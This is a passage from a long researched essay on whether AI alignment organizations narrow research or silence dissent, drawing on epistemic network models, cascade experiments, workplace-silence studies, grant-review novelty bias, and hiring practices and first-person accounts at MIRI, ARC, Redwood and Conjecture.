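If the optimist had seen only her own result, and not her colleague's unlucky one, she would still have put the chance at about 56% and run another trial of the treatment.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. He compared three arrangements: a ring, in which researchers see only their two neighbours' results; the same ring plus one member whose results everyone sees; and a fully connected group, in which everyone sees all the results. The ring found the better option most often. The fully connected group found it least often but was the fastest, because good results spread through it as quickly as bad ones.

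The member whom everyone watches resembles a leading organization or funder. Bala and Goyal had called such people a "royal family", and found that adding one to an infinitely long line of researchers could make the whole line settle on the wrong answer. In Zollman's comparison, however, the ring with one prominent member still did better than the group in which everybody saw everybody. The total number of connections mattered more than whether one person had most of them.

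Two early organizations could end an alignment agenda in the same way as the two unlucky trials. Each tries B for a year, gets little out of it and moves its staff to A. A newcomer then sees that two serious groups tried B and stopped. Without their reasons, she can't tell whether B was refuted, the groups had an unlucky year, or the one person who understood B left. Publishing the results would let her judge how strong they were. But B would still end if everyone reasonably gave up on it after seeing them, so somebody also has to keep working on it.

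### How far the case for less communication goes

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that silence seldom made science more reliable, which gives organizations little justification for secrecy. In the original simulations, the worse option succeeded 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time and disappeared at 52.5%.

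The ring's advantage also shrank as groups grew. At the original success rates, a fully connected group of 100 found the better option in 99.12% of runs, and a ring of 100 found it in every run. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when the options are hard to tell apart, the group is small and each round produces little data, and that otherwise it just slows the group down.

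Alignment research may well meet those conditions, since a given agenda often has few researchers and their results are hard to interpret. But Rosenstock and colleagues stress that such simple models match real communities only loosely. Other models reach the opposite conclusion. In one they cite, some participants are biased and try to sway the rest, and better-connected communities do better. This could matter in a field where companies with commercial interests fund much of the work. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity* also favours constant communication, for scientists who judge approaches by different standards. It recommends that they share even the approaches they think little of, because a colleague with other standards may find one invaluable. Alignment researchers seem to be in this position, since they disagree about what alignment is.

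The best-known historical example is also doubtful. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) used the history of stomach ulcers, which bacteria turned out to cause. On the usual account, a large, influential 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach and led researchers to drop the bacterial hypothesis for decades. But *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analysed the literature from the decade before the study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the hypothesis. Radomski and colleagues think other historical cases of harm from too much communication may be hard to find.

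The need for some temporary diversity is much better supported than the case for isolation. Rosenstock and colleagues note that all the models they discuss share this need, and they suggest that the diversity could come from stubborn or exploratory researchers, or from a rule about how much data a community needs before it drops an approach. Either would let people see all the evidence. Zollman found that extreme initial beliefs could also preserve diversity, but that combining them with limited information made the diversity permanent, so the community never reached the truth. A stubborn founder who publishes everything is therefore much safer than a stubborn founder who keeps the group's results private.

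Someone still has to fund the stubborn researchers. In the example with a hundred researchers, a funder who thought A was three times as promising as B would have to pay 39 people to work on B.

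## Experiments and field studies on silence and the judging of new ideas

People in the cascade model copy others as soon as the odds even slightly favour it. Economists have found in laboratory experiments that most people stick to their own evidence for longer than the model predicts. Other researchers have interviewed employees about what they didn't tell their bosses, or compared evaluators' scores for familiar and unfamiliar proposals.

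### Do people copy as much as the model assumes?

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the model into a game with two urns. One of the urns was in use, and participants didn't know which. Each in turn saw a private draw from it and then publicly guessed which urn it was, and was paid for a correct guess. When the early guesses clearly favored one urn, later participants usually followed them, even when their own draws suggested the other.

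People who make the same guess one after another are not necessarily in a cascade. They may still be weighing their own evidence, and would change their guess if they drew strong enough evidence against it. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) therefore measured participants' beliefs as well as their choices. Nobody has a similar measure for alignment researchers who all work on the same agenda.

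Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind and identified the cases where participants would have earned more by going against their own evidence and copying others. In most of those cases, they didn't copy. The average participant gave up her own evidence only when the odds against it were higher than 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified it. In the working-paper version, Weizsäcker put participants' earnings in these cases at 53% of what was possible, barely more than random guessing would have earned.

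The size of this effect is disputed. In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) used a different measure of how well people learn from others. According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, they confirmed that people copy too little but found the shortfall significantly smaller.

If people do follow a 2-to-1 rule, cascades become more accurate. Suppose again that each researcher's evidence points to the right agenda with probability p = 0.7, and that everyone knows about the rule. When the second researcher's evidence conflicts with the first one's choice, he now trusts his own evidence instead of flipping a coin, so his choice reveals what he knew. If both choose A, a third researcher with evidence for B faces odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, in favour of A. She copies them, and a cascade begins. The chance that it is the right one is

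p² / (p² + (1 − p)²),

which comes to 84%, compared with 75% in the standard model. If each person's evidence is right only 60% of the time, a cascade needs a lead of three people instead of two, and its chance of being right rises from 63% to 77%.

The 2-to-1 rule also weakens the influence of a well-informed first organization. In the standard model, everyone copies the first organization if it is even slightly more accurate. Under the rule, it would have to be right more than 82% of the time before a second organization that is right 70% of the time copied it whatever its own evidence showed. Stubborn people tend to do worse as a result, but those who choose later benefit from seeing what they knew.

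This makes a cascade a poorer explanation when someone who has worked on agenda B for two years moves to A, since she has plenty of evidence of her own. It remains a good explanation for newcomers, because someone who has read two blog posts about each agenda has little evidence of her own, whereas a participant in an urn experiment has seen a draw and can work out roughly what it is worth. The experimenters also paid participants only for being right, which leaves out the possibility that an experienced researcher keeps believing in B but stops mentioning it because of what her colleagues would think.

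### What employees keep to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees about concerns they hadn't raised with their bosses. The interviewees were part-time MBA students who worked full-time in industries such as consulting, financial services and advertising. A summary by Psych Safety reports that 34 of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

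They most often withheld concerns about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor (37.5% of cases). Disagreement about a research agenda can easily fall into this category, because saying that an agenda the founder invented won't work also questions the founder's judgement.

The most common reason for silence was fear of a negative label, which could damage relationships the employee valued. The third most common, according to NYU Stern, was the belief that speaking up would make no difference. Milliken and colleagues also describe how the social consequences of speaking up can reduce a person's influence. A researcher might therefore keep quiet about the research agenda so that people will still listen to her about next month's experiment. Workers in Prendergast's model slant their reports for money, but this motive could operate even in a nonprofit that pays everyone the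 same.

The 85% figure shows that silence is common, but it includes people who kept quiet only once in their careers. It doesn't measure how often silence hid something useful, and a few of those 34 concerns were probably wrong. Forty MBA students are also a small and unusual sample.

*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) examines why people withhold even suggestions meant to help their organization. Its four studies started with interviews in a large corporation and then a survey to see whether the findings applied elsewhere. They found that people take certain rules about speaking up for granted. A blog summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five. Roughly, they are that the boss will take a suggestion as personal criticism, that you need solid data or a solution before you speak, that you shouldn't go over the boss's head, that you shouldn't embarrass the boss,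 and that speaking up has bad consequences.

The rule about solid data particularly hinders new research directions. A researcher who finds a bug in an evaluation script can fix it before mentioning it, but one who wants to spend two years on a new theory of how goals form can't produce the theory first. The data that would make her proposal respectable would come from the work she is asking permission to do.

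Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs helped explain silence even after accounting for other factors. Surveys can't show how often the beliefs are mistaken, because an employee who thinks his boss punishes criticism may be right. But if people bring such rules from earlier jobs or school, a founder who has never punished anyone could still hear very little criticism, and announcing an open-door policy might not help much. Asking a particular person for a half-formed objection might help more, because it makes clear that the person doesn't need data before speaking up.

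In *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Morrison and See describe three studies they ran with Caitlin Pan in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. The studies included a laboratory experiment and a survey of healthcare workers. A junior researcher on a one-year contract probably feels more powerless than most, and could reasonably prefer leaving to speaking up.

### How evaluators score unfamiliar proposals

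A researcher who speaks up still needs someone to judge the idea well. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied this by redesigning part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the faculty, only some of whom had published on the disease, and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals. This produced 2,130 scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Applicants and evaluators didn't know each other's identities, and the evaluators worked alone.

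The evaluators disagreed widely. Differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences in how strictly evaluators scored accounted for 19%.

Evaluators scored the proposals closest to their own expertise about one point lower than the most distant ones. Because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, this is good evidence that closeness lowered the scores. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more of a proposal's flaws. When they ranked the proposals by the closest experts' scores instead of everyone's, the average proposal moved about 32 places out of 150.

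They measured novelty by counting the pairs of keywords in a proposal that had never appeared together in the published literature, using the standard keywords that librarians assign to medical research. A straight-line estimate puts the most novel proposals 2.67 points below the least novel. But a little novelty raised a proposal's score, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty. In an earlier working paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), the same team found that doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty.

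The finding about novelty is less secure than the one about expertise. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for other differences between proposals, and they could do this for only 689 of the scores. They also couldn't observe how good the proposals were. They acknowledge that very novel research might have worse prospects on average, in which case the evaluators were right. One reason to doubt this is that novel projects should also vary more in quality, so their scores should be more spread out, but they weren't.

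Waiting to see how the research turns out might not settle the matter either. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, argues that short-term citation counts can miss the value of novel work. A funder who drops novel projects because they have few citations after three years could be repeating the evaluators' mistake.

In AI safety, a proposal can be unfamiliar to its reviewers without being novel. Agent foundations, for example, is unfamiliar to a team of interpretability researchers, but it isn't new. If the medical results applied, the team would score an agent foundations proposal slightly higher than an agent foundations researcher would, and would give its lowest scores to proposals that combined ideas nobody had combined before. The results may not extend this far. Boudreau and colleagues point out that all their evaluators were medical researchers,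 so even the most distant pairings of evaluator and proposal probably had more in common than interpretability and agent foundations do.

*Biases in the selection stage of bottom-up strategy formulation* (Reitzig and Sorenson, 2013) analysed innovation proposals at a large multinational consumer goods firm and found that evaluators were biased towards ideas from their own part of the organization. This seems to contradict the medical school's result, but the anonymous process there removed most social ties. Evaluators who know who wrote a proposal could be harsh about the kind of work they understand best and still be generous to their friends.

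Favouring people one knows is not always a mistake. Boudreau and colleagues discuss an earlier study of the US National Institutes of Health, which found that grant committees were more likely to fund proposals that cited their members' work. The committees' decisions on those proposals also matched a measure of research quality more closely, so they seem to have been both biased towards familiar research and better at judging it. An alignment group that funds only its own agenda might also claim to be better at judging that research, and it might be partly right.

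*Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) found the same hump-shaped response to novelty in a professional services firm. According to Bocconi University, the firm had offices in 33 countries, and eight panels of senior managers and leading engineers allocated money to research ideas. Projects of intermediate novelty received the largest share of the money they requested, and very novel ones received a smaller share. The study is observational, so, like the medical one, it has difficulty showing that the rejected projects deserved better. But it involved real budgets and a different kind of work, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to medicine.

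The panels' decisions also depended on who sat on them and how busy they were, according to ESMT Berlin. Criscuolo recommends bringing in outside experts who have no relationship with the applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement if necessary, and says the drug company GlaxoSmithKline has done this. In a more recent field experiment, *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), 354 evaluators assessed 101 designs for a NASA robotic arm. The paper concludes that varied expertise helps organizations recognize innovations. Boudreau and colleagues are more pessimistic because they think averaging more opinions won't correct a mistake that most evaluators share. These positions are compatible if the added evaluators think differently, but adding people trained on the same agenda would help little.

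Small biases in separate decisions can also change an organization's direction. *Fading corporate survival prospects*, a field study of a pharmaceutical company based in Germany, traces how biased choices between individual projects unbalanced the portfolio and undermined the company's deliberate strategy. This is a single case, but the same could happen at a safety organization if each proposal competes separately against the favoured one, even when leaders sincerely want a mix of agendas.

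### What happens when a dominant scientist dies

A prominent person can discourage a research direction before anyone submits a proposal. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still active in research. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

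After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years the increase had made up for the loss. It came mainly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. Much of the new work was influential, and the number of papers by people who had never written with the star that ended up in the most-cited 1% rose by 38%. The newcomers worked on the subfield's usual topics but drew on newer research from outside it, and they mostly didn't overturn existing work.

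Direct gatekeeping by the stars explains very little of this. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such prominent figures. In line with this, outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the death of a star with an above-median citation record, but by only about 4% after the death of a less-cited one.

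The star's collaborators may have been able to keep outsiders out of the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues examined this among the more eminent stars. After the star's death, output by outsiders rose by 14% where relatively few of the star's co-authors had served on grant panels, but there was no detectable rise where more of them had. Output by outsiders also rose less in subfields whose papers were closely related to each other (7%) than in looser subfields (22%). These comparisons show only correlations, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

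The deaths are close to a natural experiment, especially the 41% that were sudden, so they probably caused the rise in outside work. It is less certain why outsiders had stayed away. They may have feared a hostile reception, or they may have sensibly assumed that the star would solve the best problems first and worked elsewhere until there was room. Fear of hostility would count as suppression, even though the star did nothing, while waiting for room would be closer to an efficient division of labour, like the one Kitcher recommends. Publication records can't distinguish these motives, and Azoulay and colleagues didn't ask the newcomers why they had waited.

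### What applies to a small, mission-driven group

None of these studies took place in an AI safety organization, where some conditions probably encourage speaking up and others discourage it. A shared mission should make people more willing to speak, because an alignment researcher may believe that the wrong agenda could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas an advertising employee loses very little by keeping quiet about a clumsy workflow. But the fear of damaging relationships is likely to be worse in a group of fifteen, where a reputation for negativity reaches everyone within days and colleagues may also be friends, housemates and future references.

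A small group also can't copy the medical school's anonymous process, because everyone would quickly recognize who wrote each proposal. The bias that Reitzig and Sorenson found is therefore a better guide to what would happen there. The lesson about busy panels is relevant too, because many small nonprofits have no panel, only a founder who reads proposals between calls with funders and has little time for a long document in unfamiliar vocabulary.

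The novelty penalty may be a different size in AI safety than in medicine. People who joined AI safety when it was obscure chose an unusual field, and they may enjoy strange ideas more than medical professors do. They could still misjudge such ideas. Boudreau and colleagues attribute the penalty to experts interpreting new work through concepts built for older work, which people who like novelty can do as easily as anyone else. Medical researchers can also correct themselves by eventually seeing whether patients recover, while alignment researchers mostly lack a comparable check.

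The evidence on gatekeeping transfers least well to AI safety organizations. The eminent biologists had little formal power over outsiders, who had their own laboratories and could apply for their own grants. The founder of a safety nonprofit decides who has a job and what they work on, so finding little direct gatekeeping in biology is no reason to expect little of it in a nonprofit. The deterrent effect of a respected figure probably does carry over, adding to the founder's formal power. Outsiders may also find it harder to move in once a founder is gone. A subfield of biology keeps its journals and public funding when a star dies, but a small nonprofit that loses its founder may not have the money to hire outsiders.

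## How alignment organizations choose whom to hire

The founder of a small nonprofit can set its research direction for years with a handful of hires. Those hires may agree with the founder because the job required it, or because the founder was looking for something else, such as an unusual mathematical skill, or recruited among friends. Job adverts and hiring updates help distinguish these cases because they record what an organization asked for, and sometimes why.

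### Problem, approach and ties

Safety organizations naturally prefer people who think advanced AI could do great harm. People who share this belief disagree about what to do, so hiring for it doesn't exclude most research agendas. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) recommended the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind to people who wanted to work on alignment, although he ran MIRI, whose research was quite different from theirs.

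Belief in the organization's approach is a much narrower requirement than belief that AI is dangerous. Someone might think that AI could end civilization but that interpretability won't help. An interpretability group that asked her only about the danger would be happy with her answer, but it might not hire her if it asked about its method.

Hiring people with social ties to the founders can narrow an organization's research even if nobody asks candidates about their research agendas. People who know a founder have often read the same posts and learned the subject from the same people. But ties also help founders judge candidates, because working with someone for three months reveals more than two interviews would.

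Only hiring for a shared approach or for ties directly narrows an organization's research. Both criteria are easy to confuse with concern about the problem, partly because the terms are vague. For example, MIRI (2017) said it mainly wanted programming ability and "value alignment" in software engineers. "Value alignment" could mean caring about humanity's future or seeing the problem the way MIRI did.

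### MIRI and research taste

MIRI was more explicit about wanting a kind of agreement from the researchers it hired. Soares wrote that it used to require an "extremely close fit" on research taste, roughly a sense of which problems are worth working on and what progress on them looks like. By 2018 it had just relaxed this requirement to accept people who were "fairly close".

He explained that the work had changed. Previously, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician. Its new directions involved writing software to test ideas and provided more guideposts than agent foundations did. A programmer knows something is wrong when her code fails to compile, whatever her research taste, but someone who spends a year looking for the right definition of agency gets no such signal, so her employer has to rely on her judgement.

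This is a good reason to care about taste. It also means an organization will demand the most agreement where it has the least evidence that could correct a shared mistake.

Soares said applicants didn't need a PhD, a background in machine learning or any research experience, as long as they were capable and thought naturally in mathematics or code. But he warned that people who weren't excited by logical inductors or functional decision theory, two of MIRI's earlier theories, probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. A sceptic who read this had little reason to apply, so some of the selection would have happened before anyone applied.

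He also said that MIRI intended to fund, or help find funding for, "any deep, good, and truly new ideas in alignment", including ideas outside its agenda. An organization that does this can hire narrowly without depriving competing research of money. But MIRI would still decide which outside ideas were good, presumably using the same taste.

Three years later, MIRI (2021) described a stricter filter. It offered $1.2 million in prizes for a collection of interactive stories annotated with the author's reasoning at each step, to test whether language models could learn to show such reasoning. It also hoped to find and hire someone who could run the project. MIRI wanted to pursue several of Yudkowsky's other ideas and needed people to lead them. Soares compared this to finding good founders, but harder, because MIRI needed "people who have affinity for a particular project" that they had not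 devised themselves.

MIRI's stated reason was that it wanted project leaders who could understand why an idea was promising with relatively little of Yudkowsky's time, and then develop it without constant correction. This is almost exactly the motive for screening in Van den Steen's model.

Calling this filter suppression would be unfair. Someone hired to lead a project ought to like it, and MIRI stated the requirement openly. The filter also applied only to people who would lead MIRI's own projects, and MIRI gave higher priority to finding researchers with promising new ideas. A dissenter's chances depended on whether MIRI's leaders saw any hope in her idea, and they might see none even if the idea was good.

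In the story project, MIRI paid to test an approach that its leaders doubted. Many alignment proposals assume that humans will be able to read an AI's thoughts. Soares had little hope for such plans, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence, and they invited the plans' supporters to suggest changes that would make the experiment a better test. But only Yudkowsky or people he chose would decide whether each entry was good enough. MIRI closed the project in May 2024.

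### Getting to know MIRI first

Personal contact was a normal route into MIRI. MIRI recommended that people interested in agent foundations posts interact with its researchers, and it was hiring for those posts much more slowly than for engineering ones. Software engineers could attend a four-and-a-half-day workshop on AI risk, which MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who handled much of its recruiting, admitted only people he thought were probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. The workshops had wider aims than recruitment, but they gave MIRI and the attendees time to find out whether they saw things the same way.

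Arthur, in *AIRCS Workshop*, described being turned down after going through this process. He applied after seeing a February 2019 post by Shlegeris encouraging software engineers in his community to do so. Arthur was unsure what MIRI did, but it seemed to involve type theory and category theory, which he thought sounded fun. The rejection didn't surprise him, and he was more surprised that MIRI had considered him at all. Someone involved replied that he was really smart, agreed that it was awkward to mix with people who might hire you, and disputed some of the remarks he attributed to others. Nothing in this exchange suggests that MIRI rejected him for favouring another agenda.

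Arthur's uncertainty does point to a side effect of MIRI's 2018 decision to keep most of its new research private. Applicants couldn't assess the private work, so they had to decide largely on whether they trusted the people doing it. A policy like this can select for people who trust the founders rather than people who believe in the approach. Soares acknowledged that sharing less would make it harder to attract and evaluate researchers and give MIRI fewer chances to try out collaborations.

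### Redwood Research and Conjecture

In 2023, anonymous critics published long assessments of Redwood Research and Conjecture. They relied partly on confidential conversations, which outsiders can't check. Their main complaint about hiring was that both organizations lacked experience.

The critics wrote that Redwood recruited almost exclusively from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and from which AI safety has drawn many of its researchers and much of its money. They also thought Redwood had too few senior machine-learning researchers. The most experienced one had spent four years at OpenAI, which they considered comparable to the experience of a new PhD graduate.

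The critics connected this to a failed project in which Redwood tried to train a language model never to continue a story with someone getting hurt. Redwood repeatedly trained the model on examples that made it fail. The critics thought the failure was predictable, because hundreds or thousands of machine-learning researchers had made similar attempts over nearly a decade. Consulting specialists, or reading more of their work, might have saved time and money.

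Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, thought instead that Redwood had chosen a good problem but had been too slow to abandon methods that weren't working. He conceded that unfamiliarity with the literature had caused some of the delay. He wrote that a typical machine-learning researcher would have called the problem infeasible, but that he himself wouldn't have avoided it for that reason. He also rated Shlegeris, by then Redwood's chief technology officer, as equal overall to a research scientist at a top university, which led some of the critics to think more highly of Shlegeris.

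Steinhardt's reply shows that adding conventional experts could also narrow an organization's research, since they might veto the strange projects that a safety nonprofit exists to try. The experts Redwood lacked would have brought different beliefs but might not have been more willing to explore.

Redwood gave the critics feedback and corrections before publication, and privately disputed their claim that its leaders didn't see work culture or diversity as a priority. That dispute doesn't show whether Redwood hired people for agreeing with it. A background in effective altruism is evidence that someone cares about the problem and has social ties to the community, but it is much weaker evidence of which agenda they prefer. Redwood changed its agenda several times in its first two years, so recruiting from one community evidently didn't commit it to one direction, though it may have limited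 the alternatives its staff thought of.

The length of Redwood's job trials is more worrying. The critics had heard of one that lasted four months, and of candidates who found the pressure and uncertainty of their trials stressful. A long trial measures skill well, but it also puts a researcher in the position of Prendergast's worker for months, with little job security.

Conjecture also recruited heavily from effective altruism, and grew from four people in late 2021 to at least 22 by the time of the critique. The critics objected that its leaders had little research experience and that growing so fast before it had promising results would make it harder to change course. Conjecture had readily acknowledged its team's inexperience, though it accepted only some of the criticisms of its research. The critics didn't claim that Conjecture hired people for agreeing with its founders.

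Conjecture sought out people who think differently for Refine, an incubator it ran in 2022 to produce independent researchers with original agendas. Judging by its organizer's retrospective, Refine didn't achieve this. An organization can sincerely recruit such people and still not get a new research direction from them.

The critics also advised people to work at most other safety organizations rather than at Conjecture. If readers followed this advice, the remaining applicants would have been disproportionately people who trusted Conjecture's leaders more than its critics. Even justified warnings from outsiders can make a group more like-minded in this way.

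### Adverts and fellowships in 2025 and 2026

Some organizations still ask for agreement with their views in job adverts. MIRI posted *Technical Governance Researcher* (2025) in September 2025 and still listed it in May 2026. MIRI asked for people "broadly aligned" with its values and willing to work towards its goals and on the team's research directions. It summarized its goals as the world needing to build an off switch for AI. It also wanted people who would point out flaws in their own and others' thinking.

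These requests are compatible, because a researcher can doubt that governments will ever agree to an off switch and still be willing to design one. Her doubts might even improve the design, but she would have less room to argue that the team should work on something else. The job is in governance, so the advert doesn't show how MIRI would hire for alignment research today.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also recruited for enthusiasm about its approach. When hiring for early 2022, ARC said people should apply "most of all" if they were excited about proposing the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples in its report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. Applicants didn't need a research background. Since finding counterexamples was part of the job, ARC was selecting people who liked its research question and would look for flaws in its proposed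 solutions.

In a more recent advert for people who could start by the end of 2026, ARC offered visits of one to three months to assess fit. It expected to invite a third to a half of the visitors to stay, and would consider skipping the visit only for people whose research record outsiders could easily assess.

Fellowships are another way into alignment organizations. MIRI's *Careers* page directs early-career researchers to programmes where its governance staff act as mentors, including MATS, which pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. Mentors in such programmes typically choose fellows to work on the mentors' own agendas. This makes sense for each mentor, who has a few months and can't supervise a project she doesn't understand.

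Across a whole programme, the mentors' agendas determine what newcomers learn. For example, a programme might have 40 mentors who take two fellows each, with 36 mentors working on prosaic alignment and four on agent foundations. It would then train 72 fellows in the first and eight in the second, even if the applicants were evenly divided. If the next mentors came from among these fellows, the imbalance would persist without anyone preferring it. An agenda with no mentors gets no fellows. A fellowship inside an AI company would work the same way if its staff supplied the projects.

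Some programmes leave more room for dissent. MIRI's *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* described an eight-week programme for early 2026 in which fellows could choose a project from a list or design one related to the team's agenda. One of the programme's main goals was to find full-time staff. MIRI suggested testing the common assumption that existing AI chips are too insecure for remote monitoring, which a fellow could have overturned. Another suggested project was to work out how to monitor chip production during a halt in AI development, which a fellow could do without deciding whether a halt would be wise.

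Interviews about mission fit at AI companies, like MIRI's phrase "value alignment", can mix up concern about catastrophic risks with belief in the employer's strategy. An interviewer who asks whether a candidate takes those risks seriously is testing her concern, but one who asks whether she thinks safety researchers should work at the companies building the most powerful models is testing whether she believes in the strategy. A candidate who answered no to the second question might be a poor fit for the job, but a company that rejected everyone who did would hear that objection less often.

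Social networks also affect hiring. When MIRI began recruiting communications staff for 2026, it first sought people in its network and planned a wider search for January. Forethought, which researches AI strategy rather than technical alignment, offered £10,000 for recommending a successful candidate for senior research fellow and £5,000 for research fellow, according to its *(Senior) Research Fellow*. It wanted recommendations that made a difference, so the payments should reward people for suggesting candidates it would otherwise have missed.

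Networks may also select for style more than opinion. *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)* describes a loose pattern in how most people at Forethought seem to think and prefer to discuss research, typically by writing a fairly coherent document and collecting comments. The writer found that conversations with some other people went differently and led to different ideas. A group that hires people who enjoy its style of discussion could therefore miss some ideas, even if it never asks candidates what they believe.

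People outside the network may not get as far as an interview. *AI safety undervalues founders* describes shared offices such as Constellation, which Redwood ran in Berkeley, as "frequented by grantmakers and AI safety tastemakers". A researcher with a desk there can explain an unfamiliar agenda over several lunches instead of relying on a cover letter alone, as someone elsewhere may have to.

### Testing whether hiring narrows research

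According to their statements, MIRI makes agreement about research a hiring criterion, and ARC comes close to doing so. At Redwood and Conjecture, agreement looks more like a possible by-product of where they recruited. None of these adverts, updates or critiques reports what rejected applicants believed or how staff beliefs differed by year of joining, so they can't show how much these hiring practices changed anyone's research.

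An organization could test whether belief in its approach affects whom it hires by asking applicants to rank several research agendas before their first interview and keeping the answers from the interviewers. It could then compare applicants who did equally well on the same technical test. If those who favoured other agendas received fewer offers, belief in the approach would be affecting the decision. If they received as many offers but turned more of them down, the applicants' own choices would explain why fewer of them joined. The organization could make the same comparison between applicants with and without a personal connection to its staff.

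Researchers would also need to survey staff again after a year or two, including those who had left. Soares wrote that many people who come to find MIRI's views compelling first think them weird or wrong, and change their minds over months or years. He acknowledged that false but persuasive ideas might cause such a change. A survey of current staff alone would not distinguish between people who agreed when they arrived, people whom colleagues persuaded, and people who stayed because the dissenters had gone.

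A single small organization would struggle to learn much from this test. Suppose ARC had twenty visitors, ten of whom favoured its approach, and invited six of those ten to stay but only three of the others. If ARC had picked the nine at random, at least six would have favoured its approach about 18% of the time, so the difference is only weak evidence that ARC prefers people who agree with it. Fellowship programmes with hundreds of applicants are better placed to run the test, provided they ask about research agendas before applicants know which mentors are available.

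## First-person accounts of keeping quiet

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, and Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, have described at length what researchers stop saying once they have the job. Both blame themselves as well as other people. Some of the people they blame replied in public, so outsiders can check parts of both accounts.

### Jessica Taylor at MIRI

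Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) starts with what she liked. She had turned down a better-paid job at Google, and she did some of her best research at MIRI, including work on logical induction. In 2021 she still didn't regret going there.

She complains about the period after MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. MIRI became very secretive, she writes, and she learned almost nothing about many of her colleagues' projects. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other about their work, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

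The rule makes sense as a way to keep secrets, because if people refuse to answer only when they have something to hide, refusing gives them away. But in a group of ten researchers, there are 45 pairs who might discover over lunch that their projects overlap, and under this rule one executive has to notice every overlap. Someone who doubts a project also can't easily find out whether anyone shares her doubts. Both problems would arise even if the executive were fair to every research direction.

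Taylor also disagreed with the prevailing view at MIRI about how soon human-level AI would arrive and how secretive researchers should be. She recalls that people tried hard to change her mind and argued that she endangered the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. When she considered writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, people discouraged her. They thought a real conversation on the subject among rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning, would make AI arrive sooner. Executives also discouraged her from revealing things that could harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality.

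One person told Taylor that she could doubt that AI was near only if she believed she was better than Yudkowsky at judging whose reasoning to trust. That is a demand for deference, made by someone other than Yudkowsky, who would have benefited from it. Taylor later added a note that Yudkowsky would strongly disagree with this way of settling questions. His followers may have enforced a norm that he didn't hold, which is possible in Li and Van den Steen's model.

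She gives several reasons for staying silent until 2021. She feared how people would respond, cared about her former colleagues, felt that even mild criticism might do harm, and for a long time wasn't sure whether she or the leadership was being unreasonable. Nobody pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but the restrictions on discussing AI made it hard to explain what she had felt unable to discuss. She wrote her account after readers of LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, responded well to Zoe Curzi's similar account of another organization, Leverage Research. This suggests that she was more afraid of the community's reaction than of MIRI itself, which had not employed her for four years.

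Taylor suspects that MIRI wouldn't have hired her if she had tended to trust her own judgement over an organization's. If she is right, MIRI's hiring favored people who would keep quiet as well as people who agreed.

### How well her account holds up

Nate Soares of MIRI replied under her post. He believed that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but he recognized some of the conversations and felt that she had misunderstood or misconstrued him. He was reluctant to reply because other people might conclude that they couldn't criticize a former employer without the employer arguing back.

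Soares's main example concerned a plan for preventing an AI catastrophe. Taylor had written that he often said such a plan was necessary, and that it might require using AI-designed nanotechnology to create an emulation of a human mind. Soares said that he would have called this his "current best concrete idea", that he had never had much confidence in it, and that by "we" he meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor answered that she had offered the plan only as an example. Her post does introduce it with "may, for example", which Soares left out when he quoted her.

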